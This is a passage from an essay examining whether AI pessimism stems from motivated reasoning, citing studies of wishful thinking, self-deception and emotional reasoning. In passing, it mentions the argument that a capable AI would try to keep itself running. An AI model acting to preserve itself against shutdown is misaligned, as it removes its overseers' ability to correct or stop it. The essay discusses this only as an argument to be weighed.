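But the price in Caplan's theory is the price of being wrong, which he defines as the wealth a person implicitly gives up by moving further from the unbiased view. He writes that someone who thinks the world ends tomorrow might quit her job and spend everything in her bank account, and then wake up unemployed and broke. She is worse off only because the world didn't end. Most of what AI pessimists complain about doesn't depend on whether they are wrong. A pessimist who lies awake at night is just as frightened if her forecast is right, and her relatives laugh at her either way.

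Caplan says of penalties like ridicule that "the danger is deviance, not error." A man alone on a desert island could safely hold almost any view of history. If a second castaway arrived, the first man might lose some of the newcomer's respect by holding an odd view, but he would lose just as much by holding a sensible one if the newcomer's were bizarre. Ridicule therefore pushes people toward the opinions of those around them, which makes them more accurate only if those opinions are accurate. Ridicule does give a pessimist a reason to abandon her belief, so if she keeps it, that is some evidence that she doesn't hold it for pleasure, but it gives her much less reason to check whether the belief is true.

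By Caplan's measure, people often lose little by being pessimistic about AI. He points out that a person who thinks the earth began in 4004 B.C. still drives to work, eats lunch and watches TV. An accountant who privately expects AI to kill everyone by 2040 can do the same. If he is wrong, he is harmed only by the changes he made because of the forecast, as Soares will be if he reaches old age without savings. Someone who abandons a career to work on AI risk is risking more, since she could waste years of her life.

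The effect of his opinion on public policy is no check on the accountant either. Caplan puts the expected price of a mistaken vote at

*p* × *D*,

where *D* is how much more the better policy is worth to the voter and *p* is the chance that his vote decides the result. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to him and he has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, voting the wrong way costs him a tenth of a cent. One citizen's opinion about whether to slow AI down has about as little effect. So Caplan's theory predicts plenty of self-indulgent belief about AI, among optimists as well as pessimists. Betting is less help than usual, because a pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. The optimist can get around this by paying first, with the pessimist agreeing to pay back a larger sum later if everyone is still alive.

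The theory is also hard to apply to particular people. Caplan borrows an example from the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, who observed that most Muslim soldiers preferred defeat to death, though they believed that anyone who fell in a holy war would go to paradise. Caplan thinks they began to doubt paradise when the belief became dangerous. He and Mosca both allow that a few soldiers fought to the end, and Caplan compares them to the handful of people who climb Mount Everest despite the risk. If we heard only about the soldiers who died, we would think that danger had no effect on belief. Anyone who learns about AI pessimism from the people who gave up fortunes for it could be misled in the same way. It would be more informative to know how many people were excited by the arguments for catastrophe but lost interest when they would have had to act on them.

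Even if a pessimist could rule out motive, she might still be wrong. Caplan thinks that the more bizarre a mistake is, the harder it is to blame on a lack of information. If your friend thinks he is Napoleon, it is suspicious that he chose a world-historic figure rather than someone obscure. AI pessimism gives a mixed result on this test, because it predicts something dreadful but can flatter the believer as one of the few who saw it coming. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), Jeffrey Friedman objects that Caplan is too quick to look for a motive. He says Caplan and his fellow economists find their own arguments so obvious that they assume only willfulness or irrationality could explain why the public disagrees, when people may simply not know better. Ignorance could easily cause errors in a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet.

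### Adding up the gains and losses

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in, usually without noticing that they are trading accuracy for desirability. A belief can soothe or frighten people, improve their opinion of themselves, keep them going through a long project, or help them persuade others. It can also tie them to a group, and some groups help their members find a job or a spouse. Bénabou and Tirole correct Caplan on one point, arguing that a mistaken political opinion can matter a good deal to its holder even if it doesn't affect policy, because people use their opinions to show others, and themselves, what sort of person they are.

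For AI pessimism, we can group these gains and losses under five headings:

net cost = −(comfort + standing inside the group + standing outside it + money + meaning)

Each term is the difference the belief makes to one part of a person's life, positive if it leaves her better off and negative if it leaves her worse off. The minus sign in front makes an overall loss a positive cost. Suppose a pessimist's fear counts as −4 for comfort, her family's mockery as −2 for outside standing, and a pay cut as −1 for money, but her friends' admiration counts as +3 and finding a purpose as +5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for weighing fear against friendship. Her three losses are real, but the sum in brackets is +1, so her net cost is −1 and she is slightly better off as a pessimist.

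The reply that AI pessimism is too costly to be wishful thinking usually proves only that the belief has some drawbacks, not that they outweigh its benefits. Meindertsma's two months of crying show an emotional drawback, and Kokotajlo's equity would have shown a financial one if he had lost it. Critics who list only the book deals and the admirers leave out the drawbacks.

Money is the easiest part of a belief's costs and benefits to observe, but it isn't the only part. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in Pakistan in which men were offered a bonus worth a fifth of a day's wage if they ticked a box expressing gratitude to the US government for the money. A quarter of them refused. Their answers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anybody, and Bénabou and Tirole think they were protecting their sense of who they were. The refusals are good evidence that these men were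 sincere, but little evidence of whether they were right about America or how they had arrived at their opinions.

Even if a belief leaves people worse off overall, they could still have a motive for holding it. Bénabou and Tirole stress that people can deceive themselves for a purpose and still end up worse off. For example, they may keep investing in an identity "even in the face of negative net returns."

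### How much should a heavy cost change your mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea. All the numbers here are illustrative. Imagine 200 people, each with an alarming belief of their own. Evidence led 100 of them to their belief, and motive led the other 100, so the odds are even. (Most real people are probably moved by some of both.) Suppose that 50 of the evidence-led believers pay heavily for their belief but only 20 of the motive-led ones do, because people who believe something for what it gives them tend to stop when it becomes expensive. If all we know about someone is that she has paid heavily, the chance that evidence led her to her belief is

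50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%.

That is a sizable rise from 50%, but it depends on motive-led people being much less willing to make heavy sacrifices. They may be more willing in a group that rewards sacrifice, such as one where people admire those who work themselves to exhaustion. If 40 of the motive-led believers sacrifice heavily, the chance is 50/90, or about 56%. If 60 do, it is 50/110, or about 45%, so a heavy sacrifice is then evidence of motive.

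Suppose that beliefs of this kind are true half the time when evidence led to them, and 30% of the time when motive did. Of the original 200 people, 50 + 30 = 80 are right, which is 40%. In the first case, the belief is very costly for 70 people, of whom 25 + 6 = 31 are right, or about 44%. Knowing that the belief is very costly to someone therefore raises the chance that it is true by only about four percentage points.

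| Share of motive-led believers who pay heavily | Chance that evidence led to a costly belief | Chance that a costly belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 44% |
| 40% | 56% | 41% |
| 60% | 45% | 39% |
| *Cost unknown* | *50%* | *40%* |

The gain is small because evidence-led beliefs in this example are only somewhat more reliable than motive-led ones. Even if we were certain that evidence had led someone to her belief, she would have only a 50% chance of being right. If evidence-led beliefs were true 80% of the time and motive-led beliefs 10%, the same sacrifice would raise the chance of truth from 45% to 60%. So how much weight we should give a pessimist's sacrifices depends partly on how well anyone can forecast the effects of AI. The example also assumes that, within each group, people who sacrifice a lot for their belief are right no more often than people who don't. If large sacrifices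 make people check their reasoning, the gain would be larger.

### Bulverism

Supposing that 30% of motive-led beliefs are true isn't necessarily generous, because wanting something to be true doesn't make it false. A couple who want a dry day for their wedding sometimes get one. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a claim is true merely by where it came from.

In an essay that Lewisiana dates to 1941, C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the common habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance at the bank. We can't find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's psychology. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says the only way is to "work through the sum yourself." If the arithmetic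 is wrong, then it makes sense to ask whether the man's hopes had something to do with it.

The charge of motivated pessimism is Bulverism when critics use it instead of answering the pessimists' arguments. Cegłowski mostly avoids this by arguing against the idea before he discusses the believers. Pessimists make the opposite mistake if they offer their pure motives as evidence that AI is dangerous. Lewis saw the appeal of this mistake. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him as saying that Bulverists try to show that other people's beliefs have causes while their own have reasons.

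But Lewis's advice doesn't help someone who can't do the sum, and most people can't check the technical arguments about AI. Even those who can must use judgment to estimate the probability of the outcome. If a surgeon recommends an operation and you can't read the scan, it is sensible to ask whether she earns more by operating. Her income doesn't affect whether you need the operation, but it should affect how far you trust her recommendation. Similarly, the argument that a capable AI would try to keep itself running is as good or bad as its steps, whoever makes it. But listeners who can't reconstruct Soares's estimate of the chance of extinction have to rely on his judgment, so his motives are relevant, though not decisive. Caplan gives less weight to testimony from people with an incentive to lie, but says listening to them is still "more informative than plugging your ears."

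Anyone who uses motive in this way has to use it on both sides. A safety researcher might lose her job if people stopped worrying about AI, and a developer's company might lose much of its value if people worried more. Optimism is also more comfortable, and an expert who has dismissed the danger for ten years has a reputation to protect. We could easily tell the same stories about climate change or nuclear war. A story that fits so many beliefs equally well is poor evidence about any of them. In the worked example, it would be like a cost that half of each group bears, so learning about it would not change the odds.

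A motive is easier to detect if somebody can vary it. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which pairs of people read the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. The experimenters assigned one to argue for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant, and rewarded both for correctly predicting how the judge had ruled. The two advocates made very different predictions if they knew their sides before reading the file, but disagreed far less if they learned them afterward. Nobody can randomly assign people to work for MIRI or OpenAI before they have read anything about AI. The closest substitute is to ask when a person became a pessimist and what they stood to gain or lose at the time.

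## Do people avoid beliefs that frighten them?

The costly-belief reply is based on the assumption that people tend to adopt beliefs that suit them. Unless this tendency is strong, a pessimist's fear is little evidence of how she came to her view.

AI pessimists often say they see other people avoiding frightening beliefs about AI. They describe listeners who say they would rather not think about the risk, and scientists who get annoyed when a journalist asks about extinction and then go over the counterarguments long after the interview. Some pessimists have noticed the same avoidance in themselves. Joep Meindertsma said he sometimes had to hide from the truth to function, and Yoshua Bengio has admitted that he once looked away from the risk.

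These accounts are not strong evidence, because someone who has failed to persuade an audience has a reason to blame it. Pessimists also give explanations for disbelief other than fear of the catastrophe. A manager's career may depend on AI, a young researcher may worry about looking foolish in front of senior colleagues, and many people can't picture how the catastrophe would happen. And a listener who avoids thinking about extinction may already believe it is likely, so avoiding the subject doesn't show that he is avoiding the belief.

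### Stripes, dots and electric shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people avoid an answer they have reason to fear. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory each had one wrist connected to a device that gave mild electric shocks. A patch of stripes flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it leaned left or right. If the stripes leaned in one particular direction, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Giving the other answer could not prevent the shock, and an accurate answer could win money, so people had good reason to report what they saw. The experimenters kept switching which direction signaled a possible shock, so a habit of seeing left or right couldn't explain the results.

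People were less accurate at judging which way stripes leaned when the correct answer meant they might get a shock. Online versions of the experiment replaced the shock with a loss of money and included other tasks, such as judging whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

| Participants | Threat | Task | Drop in accuracy when the answer was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | One striped patch | 4.1 points |
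| 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | One striped patch | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Losing £1 | Eight striped patches | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Losing £1 | Red and blue dots | 8.5 points |
| 300 | Losing £0.50 | Striped patches | About 14 points |
| 300 | Missing a gain of £0.50 | Striped patches | None (about 5 points *more* accurate) |

Across the first four groups, participants were right about harmless patterns 78.1% of the time and about threatening ones 69.8% of the time. So they were biased against recognizing threats, but still recognized them most of the time.

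These averages let us estimate how much more we should trust an unwelcome report than a welcome one. Suppose that 1,000 threatening patterns and 1,000 harmless ones appear. Participants correctly report a threat 698 times and wrongly report one 219 times, so a report of a threat is right

698 / (698 + 219) ≈ 76% of the time.

They correctly report safety 781 times and wrongly report it 302 times, so a report of safety is right in 781 of 1,083 cases, or about 72% of the time. The reply is therefore correct that unwelcome conclusions deserve some extra trust, but in this setting the difference is about four percentage points.

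### Does a worse prospect push harder?

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. It predicts that the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, will be

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*).

Here *σ* is how much a person suffers from anticipating a bad outcome, *q* is the chance that the outcome follows a threatening pattern, and *Z* is how bad it is. *M* is the prize for accuracy. *λ* is how hard it is for people to talk themselves out of what they saw, and it rises as the evidence gets clearer. So wishful thinking should increase as the threat gets worse and decrease as the evidence gets clearer or the prize gets bigger.

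All four main experiments supported the prediction about clear evidence. In the laboratory, for example, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns but only 2.4 for the easiest.

The prediction about prizes mostly failed. Raising the prize from £0.05 to £10 made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but it did not reduce the bias overall. It did reduce bias among people who sometimes counted the dots, which they had up to 40 seconds to do. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias whatever the prize. These results fit poorly with Bryan Caplan's theory that people give up comforting errors as those errors get more expensive. Bigger prizes helped only when they led people to examine the evidence more closely and doing so could settle the question. The sums were small, though. In the experiment with the largest bias, wishful thinking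 cost a participant about £0.87.

Making the threat worse did not clearly increase the bias either. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. This result doesn't support the argument that people must be very strongly inclined not to believe in extinction because it is about the most frightening prospect there is. But losing £5 is too different from everyone dying for the result to refute that argument.

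### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a more serious threat. It destroys a person's control of movement and thought, usually from early middle age, and kills them about 20 years after it begins. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a blood test to find out for certain whether they inherited it.

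*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined a study. Over about ten years, fewer than 10% took it to find out whether they carried the gene. Those who didn't were hopeful, even when they had clear symptoms. Doctors examined the participants regularly, and among untested people whose symptoms made the doctors at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average person put the chance of carrying the gene at 52%. Eleven percent of this group said there was no chance they carried it.

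They also lived as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't have it, even when their symptoms put their risk at 90% or more.

Oster and colleagues think people who stay untested keep the option of believing they are well, which they lose once they have a result. If so, the wish to keep that option is strong enough to affect decisions about work and family. But the hopeful estimates could have other explanations. The doctors did not tell participants what they had concluded, so some people may not have realized how bad their symptoms looked. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease can damage patients' ability to notice their own symptoms. Patients who underrate their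 own difficulties can judge other people's accurately. In the data on people at risk, those with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to report no risk at all. This fits brain damage better than a choice to be hopeful, because hope should get harder to sustain as the symptoms get worse.

People without the gene also avoided the test, which brain damage can't explain. The low rate of testing is therefore the strongest part of this evidence for the reply, and it shows people avoiding information rather than rejecting it. A person can decline a blood test and still know that her risk is 50%. The equivalent for AI is never reading the arguments, which may be more common than reading them and talking oneself out of believing them.

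### An elusive effect

Psychologists had looked for wishful thinking for decades before the Amsterdam experiments and kept finding less than they expected. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a two-color grid or a jar of beads in two colors and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colors. People gave no higher estimates when that color would win them money than when it would lose them money. In a later study in the same series, people read about two contestants, one of whom would earn them a ticket for a $75 lottery by winning. They leaned slightly toward that result. The bias disappeared when the ticket depended on whether the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points in a week, possibly because there was also a $20 prize for accuracy.

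*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed 17 reports of experiments like these. It left out surveys that only show that people tend to expect what they hope for. In 1932, for example, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the presidency, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but some voters may instead have come to like the man they already expected to win, and others may have heard only good things about their candidate. The same caution applies to the optimism of people who work at AI companies, since those who already thought AI was safe may have been more willing to take the job.

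In the experiments, how much people's wishes affected their predictions depended on the kind of prediction they made. When they made a yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance, the odds of their predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high if they wanted it. When they gave a probability or said how confident they were, there was almost no effect (0.01 standard deviations). In more realistic cases, such as a darts match between teams, the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations) and varied considerably between studies. In one of these studies, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy trivia categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music.

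The difference probably arises because a yes-or-no guess can require a tiebreaker. A player who knows that half the cards are marked can easily say "50%," but if he has to guess yes or no, hope can break the tie. People may treat AI in a similar way. Someone who would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if pressed can still say that it will be fine.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that these results differ from theirs because earlier experiments were mostly about winning money. The bias they found disappeared when they described the same payments as gains instead of losses. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's draws did involve losses. Unclear evidence probably matters too. Engelmann and colleagues also asked people in the shock experiment how confident they were, and found about as much bias in their confidence as in their answers. So wishful thinking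 can affect people's probability estimates when they have to base them on a blurred impression and can't read the probabilities off a deck of cards.

More recent work has not settled how strong the effect is. *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (2026), a study of 147 people, takes it as established that wishes affect predictions and examines how. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, rechecked five experiments from 2024 in which people shifted their beliefs toward what they wanted. The first three results held when Borghi and Shankar put back participants who had been excluded for inattention, but data and code for the other two were missing or incomplete. Rechecking old data is also a weaker test than repeating the experiment. Vosgerau's influential *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (2010) traced both optimism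 and pessimism to people misreading their own excitement, but de Molière and Harris could not reproduce the effect when they repeated the test in 2016.

### Unclear evidence about a distant danger

In some ways, AI seems well suited to wishful thinking. The feared outcome is a loss, most people can do little about it, and the evidence is unclear. A person can study AI for years and still have to rely on judgment, so even a strong wish to be accurate may not remove the bias.

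Wishful thinking about AI is also easier because nobody will soon find out who was right. Drobner, in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022), gave people information relevant to their self-esteem. Those who expected never to learn the truth interpreted the information optimistically, while those who expected to learn it immediately interpreted it neutrally. A delay of a few weeks may be enough for the bias to return. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, told people they would learn their rank on an intelligence test four weeks later, and found that they did not treat good and bad hints about it evenhandedly. These studies are about pride, though, and people may protect their opinion of their own intelligence more carefully than their opinion of the future.

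But a distant danger is also less frightening, and people have no reason to avoid a belief that doesn't frighten them. The participants in Amsterdam were waiting for a shock that could come within seconds. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone in 2045 might feel little fear. Meindertsma believed in the danger for years before it scared him. He had little fear for wishful thinking to relieve in those years, so his belief then is not evidence that he overcame wishful thinking. The temptation to think wishfully should be stronger for people who expect the catastrophe soon and can picture it.

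Participants in the experiments also had no way to stop the shock, and being able to act matters a great deal to many pessimists. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether people would be less prone to wishful thinking if they could act to prevent the bad outcome. They probably would be, because bad news is useful to someone who believes she can help avert a disaster but brings only dread to someone who can do nothing except wait. If this is right, campaigners and safety researchers were less tempted by wishful thinking than the public is, although they give the reply most often.

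### Who ends up believing it?

Even a strong tendency toward wishful thinking in the average person would not tell us much about the few who become pessimists, because they are not a random sample. Most participants in the Amsterdam experiments showed some wishful thinking, but some saw the threatening pattern too often. These differences were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between people's bias in one half of the trials and their bias in the other.

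Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI pessimism, and 900 of them lean away from frightening conclusions while the other 100 lean toward them. If the case persuades 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, 45 pessimists will come from the first group and 40 from the second. These numbers are invented, but a tenth of the population could supply nearly half of the pessimists in this way, even though the average person leans away from frightening conclusions. The extra trust we gave to unwelcome reports is a mistake for the 40, because they lean toward such conclusions. If we reverse the bias in the Amsterdam averages, a report of a threat is right about 72% of the time instead of 76%.

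Others may become pessimists because, as Meindertsma suggested, frightening ideas don't bother them. Engelmann and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their laboratory. The invitation mentioned electric shocks, so the people who came may have been unusually comfortable with them. That could explain why the bias was smaller there than in most of the online experiments.

Igor Ivanov, who looked for reassurance and found none that convinced him, is a better case for the reply. His anxious temperament alone is not a good reason to put him in the group that leans toward bad news. In the experiments, participants who felt more anxious about losing money tended to show slightly more wishful thinking, though the link was weak. It would be more useful to know whether he usually expects the worst of other uncertain things that frighten him, such as a medical test or a late phone call.

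## Can someone be motivated to believe the worst?

In twisted self-deception, a person's motives lead them to a false belief that they don't want to be true. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives the example of a jealous husband who becomes convinced that his wife is having an affair, even though he has only thin evidence and badly wants it to be false. Philosophers have written far more about straight self-deception, in which the belief is welcome, as when a husband misses obvious signs of an affair because he wants his wife to be faithful.

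A jealous husband's belief that his wife is unfaithful keeps him awake, his friends find it ridiculous, and he would be overjoyed to learn that he was wrong. He could argue, much as an AI pessimist might, that his belief is too unpleasant to be wishful thinking. He would be right, but something else he wants could still be distorting how he sees the evidence. So when Yoshua Bengio writes that he would like someone to convince him not to worry about AI, we can believe him and still leave open whether some other motive influenced his view.

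A critic who calls AI pessimists self-deceived is assuming that they are wrong about AI, because on Mele's definition people are self-deceived in believing something only if it is false. It is safer to accuse them of treating the evidence in a biased way, since Mele allows that bias sometimes leads people to a true belief. He also thinks that in typical cases of self-deception the person's own evidence favors the opposite conclusion, and that people can sometimes reasonably disagree about which side the evidence favors. People do disagree about this in the case of AI.

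### The mistake you dread most

Mele explains both kinds of self-deception with a theory he takes from the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. They think people who test an idea in everyday life are mainly trying to avoid harmful mistakes. The husband can mistakenly trust a wife who is cheating on him, or suspect a wife who isn't. Most people would find the second mistake worse, but an insecure man may dread the first more, because a husband who misses an affair does nothing to save his marriage.

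Because of his dread, he needs a lot of confidence to stop testing and conclude that his wife is faithful, but only a little to conclude that she isn't. The dread also leads him to look mostly for signs of an affair, notice them more readily, and read neutral events as suspicious. Mele stresses that the husband doesn't have to plan any of this, or even think that it is a good way to avoid being fooled.

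An invented example shows why we should distinguish these two effects. Suppose the husband starts at even odds and collects clues one at a time. If his wife is cheating, 60% of the clues look suspicious and 40% look innocent. If she is faithful, the percentages are reversed. When he has seen one more suspicious clue than innocent ones, the chance of an affair is 60%. When he has seen three more innocent clues than suspicious ones, the chance that she is faithful is about 77%. A balanced husband would wait until he was 77% sure either way. A jealous one might believe in an affair at 60% but still need 77% to believe that she is faithful.

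| How the husband tests | Wrongly believes in an affair, if she is faithful | Wrongly believes she is faithful, if there is an affair |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for 77% confidence either way | 23% | 23% |
| Needs only 60% confidence to believe in an affair | 58% | 12% |
| Also misreads a third of the innocent clues as suspicious | 88% | 3% |

The husband in the second row makes many false accusations even though he judges the odds correctly. If 200 husbands are in his position and half of their wives are cheating, about 88 will suspect a guilty wife and 58 an innocent one. About 60% of those suspicions are right, which matches how sure the husbands were. Their only mistake is to state as a certainty something they think is 60% likely.

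In the third row, the husband misjudges the odds. He is still 60% sure when he makes up his mind, but he is right only about 52% of the time. More clues won't help, because he misreads them so that a faithful wife seems to produce suspicious clues 60% of the time, the same rate he would expect from a cheating one. Watching a faithful wife for longer could therefore make him surer that she is cheating.

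Many AI pessimists give a probability, so the second effect is the more serious worry about them. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) suggests that people who like to think in degrees can take "believes" to mean "puts the chance above 50%." Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so he doesn't believe in this sense that one will happen. A low threshold for belief can't explain his estimate. Motivation could have raised it only by distorting how he read the evidence, for example by making him give too much weight to alarming results and too little to reassuring ones.

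### Who has most to lose by missing it?

The theory implies that two people can want the same thing to be true and still lean toward opposite beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers didn't produce it. He normally needs a lot of evidence to believe that they did. But if he worked for a group that campaigns for fair trade, he would lose credibility by eating such chocolate, so he would be much more alert to evidence of exploitation, even though he would still hope the farmers weren't exploited.

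A safety researcher's position is similar to the second Josh's. Her job is to notice danger, and she would be ashamed to have missed it. An ordinary person who can't do anything about AI has less to lose by missing the danger than by worrying for decades about nothing. The theory therefore gives a reason to suspect that researchers and campaigners lean toward alarm, but it predicts that most people will lean toward reassurance.

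One weakness of the theory is that we often can't know in advance which mistake somebody dreads more. In an experiment by Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine could give women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. We might have expected them to be the easiest to convince, since they had the most to lose by ignoring a real danger. A defender of the theory can answer that they dreaded needless worry, or giving up coffee, even more. But if we work out what people dread from what they end up believing, the theory can explain any result. To use it against an AI pessimist, a critic needs separate evidence of which mistake she fears more, such as how she behaves when the danger is to her health or her savings.

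### Other explanations of the jealous husband

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival accounts of what motivates unwelcome beliefs. David Pears proposes that a jealous husband who suspects his wife of infidelity has an ulterior motive, because suspicion keeps him vigilant, which helps him drive off rivals and keep her. Annette Barnes thinks such beliefs reduce anxiety. For example, someone worried that her house will burn down comes to believe she left the stove on, which makes her go back and check.

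Pears's account fits AI better than Barnes's does. Believing that AI is dangerous can keep a campaigner vigilant. But the woman with the stove gets relief because she can go home and see that it is off, and an AI pessimist has no similar way to check that AI is safe. If the pessimist's belief reduces her anxiety at all, it must do so in another way, perhaps by giving her something to work on.

Dana Nelkin suggests that the woman wants to *believe* that the stove is on, though she doesn't want it to be on. If she believes it, she will make sure that it isn't true. This would fit AI campaigners well, since they hope that a catastrophe won't happen if enough people expect one. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti objects that wanting to believe something regardless of how the world is seems absurd, even as an unconscious desire. Her objection is weaker in the campaigner's case, because a campaigner has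 a sensible reason to want *other people* to be alarmed. The campaigner can alarm them without deceiving herself, although she may persuade them more easily if she is convinced.

Galeotti also criticizes Mele, who claims that one theory covers both welcome and unwelcome beliefs but allows the motive to be a desire in some cases and an emotion, or a mixture of the two, in others. She worries that a theory with such varied motives isn't really unified. She gives emotion the main role instead. A strong fear may lead us to discount reassuring evidence when something matters a great deal to us, the evidence is unclear, and we doubt that we could cope.

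If Mele is right, the people most prone to exaggerate the danger of AI should be those who think they can do something about it, because they would lose an opportunity if they overlooked it. If Galeotti is right, the most prone should be those who feel helpless. A survey could compare the two accounts by asking people for their forecasts and how much influence they think they have, but it wouldn't show whether feeling helpless made people pessimistic or the reverse.

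### Going home to check the stove

The woman who goes home to check her stove may be entirely reasonable, even if she is almost sure that it is off. Let *p* be the chance that it is on, *F* the cost of a wasted trip and *M* the cost of a fire that she could have prevented. Ignoring the trip costs her *p* × *M* on average, and going costs her (1 − *p*) × *F* in wasted trips. So she should go home if

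*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a fire would be 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, someone who worries that she left the stove on should go home to check whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%. But she shouldn't conclude from this that the stove is probably on.

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone can support strict regulation on that basis without any motivated reasoning. Her reasoning becomes suspicious only if her estimate rises because she wants the regulation. That could happen simply because people who put the chance at 5% often have trouble getting anybody to listen. They may be tempted to emphasize the most alarming possibilities, and over time they may come to believe those possibilities are more likely than they first thought.

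*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. It describes AI transforming the world within a few years. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Consider Chilling Out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), Kokotajlo says he honestly thought the timeline was that short, but points out that a footnote on the front page gave the team's median forecasts (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened) as somewhat later than 2027. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says the attention to very short timelines is biased but can be justified, because if AI is coming that soon, people need to act now. Another commenter answers that this isn't why short forecasts spread more easily than long ones. He says anyone who wants to give short forecasts extra attention for good reasons should first correct for the attention they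 get anyway.

Valentine thinks most people can't do much with a 10% chance of doom and treat it as either impossible or certain. If he is right, a careful, unbiased forecaster can still mislead the public, and some of her readers will become much more pessimistic than she is.

Taking precautions may also strengthen the belief that there is a danger. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012), in *Behavior as information*, investigated whether anxious people infer danger from their own precautions, reasoning, "If I avoid, then there must be a danger." Someone who reasoned this way would become more certain that the stove was on each time she went home to check it.

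### Anxious, therefore in danger

It is normal to feel anxious when there is danger, but some people mistakenly infer danger from their anxiety. Psychologists call this emotional reasoning, or *ex consequentia* reasoning.

Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout tested it in 1995 with an experiment that Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe. Patients with spider phobia, panic disorder, social phobia or other anxiety disorders read short scripts and rated how dangerous each situation was. In one script, you are in a crowded elevator. The script had four endings:

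- Another passenger, whom you have liked for some time, falls into your arms, and you smile.
- You suddenly become very anxious.
- The elevator gets stuck and two people faint. One is the passenger you like, who falls into your arms, and you smile.
- The elevator gets stuck, two people faint, and you become very anxious.

The elevator works normally in the first two versions and breaks down in the last two, so a reader who went only by the facts would ignore the smiling and the anxiety. But the patients rated situations as more dangerous when the script mentioned anxiety, even if the script had nothing to do with their own disorder. A comparison group of 24 people without an anxiety disorder relied mostly on the facts.

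This could make an AI pessimist's fear a cause of her belief as well as a cost of it. She reads about AI, gets frightened, takes her fear as a sign that the danger is real, and gets more frightened. *The fallacy of ex consequentia reasoning*, a study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, describes this kind of vicious circle, in which patients' fear seems to confirm their "thoughts of impending doom."

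This result may not apply to AI, because Spencer Greenberg's survey suggested that very few people who work on existential risk and similar causes have a clinical anxiety disorder. Most of them may therefore resemble the comparison group more than the patients, although a later study found some emotional reasoning in healthy people too. The result may also have a different explanation. The experimenters told participants to imagine themselves in each scene as fully as they could, and *Feelings-As-Embodied Information* suggests that anxious people may have pictured the anxious scenes more vividly. That would fit Joep Meindertsma, whose fear began when he vividly pictured the danger.

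*Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine studies of adults and found a link between emotional reasoning and more severe anxiety, but no clear link with depression. This research therefore gives little support to Igor Ivanov's suggestion that depression and AI pessimism reinforce each other, although they could still do so in some other way.

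One of the nine studies seems especially relevant to AI pessimists, because it is about guilt. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout had 120 people write about a time they had felt guilty, a time they had felt anxious, or a neutral event. The participants then imagined that they had gone to a pub with friends and might have forgotten to check the shutters at home. Those who had written about guilt thought a burglary was more likely and would be worse than those who had written about anxiety did, even though their guilt had nothing to do with the shutters. The effect appeared mainly in people prone to guilt, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

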